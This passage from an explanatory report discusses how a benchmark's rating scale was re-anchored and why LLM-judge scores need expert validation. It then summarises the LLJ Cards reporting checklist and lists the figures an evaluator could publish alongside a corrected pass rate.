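In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) also changed how it chose which pieces of work to compare and re-anchored the scale, to keep ratings stable as new models joined. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with a rating of 1866, give or take 26. This is lower than the top rating of 1932 in June, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the best model got worse, because the scale has changed since then.

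Artificial Analysis deserves credit for numbering its versions, naming its judges and recording each change, but its comparison with human work needs careful interpretation. On the usual scale, Claude Fable 5's rating of 1818, against 1000 for the human work, implies that it would win about 99% of comparisons. That figure describes the preferences of the language models used as judges, and only expert ratings of the same work could show whether professionals agree. Fixing a model at 1600 gives the scale a reference point closer to current systems, but a rating of 1600 no longer provides a direct comparison with human work.

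### What to publish with a score

Readers need enough detail to tell whether a score still holds and whether they can compare it with another. The LLJ Cards by Chehbouni and colleagues consist of 45 questions on five cards, covering the context, the criteria, the trials, the final grader and the evaluation of its scores. The questions about the grader cover the model's family, version and size, the date of access, the sampling settings and the full prompt. Studies often omit these details, and some identify the model only as "ChatGPT", so nobody can repeat them exactly. Other questions cover whether an open alternative exists, what the evaluation cost, and what harm a wrong result could cause.

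Chehbouni and colleagues want automated scores to come with evidence of their validity and reliability, a statement of their limitations, and, if the evaluation will continue, a plan for maintaining or retiring the grader. They leave the interval between checks to the evaluator, so the plan should state what triggers a check as well as the dates.

A corrected score needs some further details. For the worked example, the evaluator could publish:

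- the weighted pass rate, 62%, with its 95% interval of 56% to 68%
- the grader's own pass rate, 72% of 5,000 replies
- the experts' pass rate, 61% of 200 replies, and how the evaluator drew the sample
- the number of experts, their professions, how closely they agreed and how the evaluator combined their ratings
- the weight given to the grader, 0.56
- the dates of the expert ratings and of the last check on the frozen set

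Where privacy allows, the evaluator should also release each expert's verdict and the grader's verdict on the 200 replies. A hospital with a stricter standard could then have its own doctors rate the same replies and calculate a new correction, without paying to grade the other 4,800 again.
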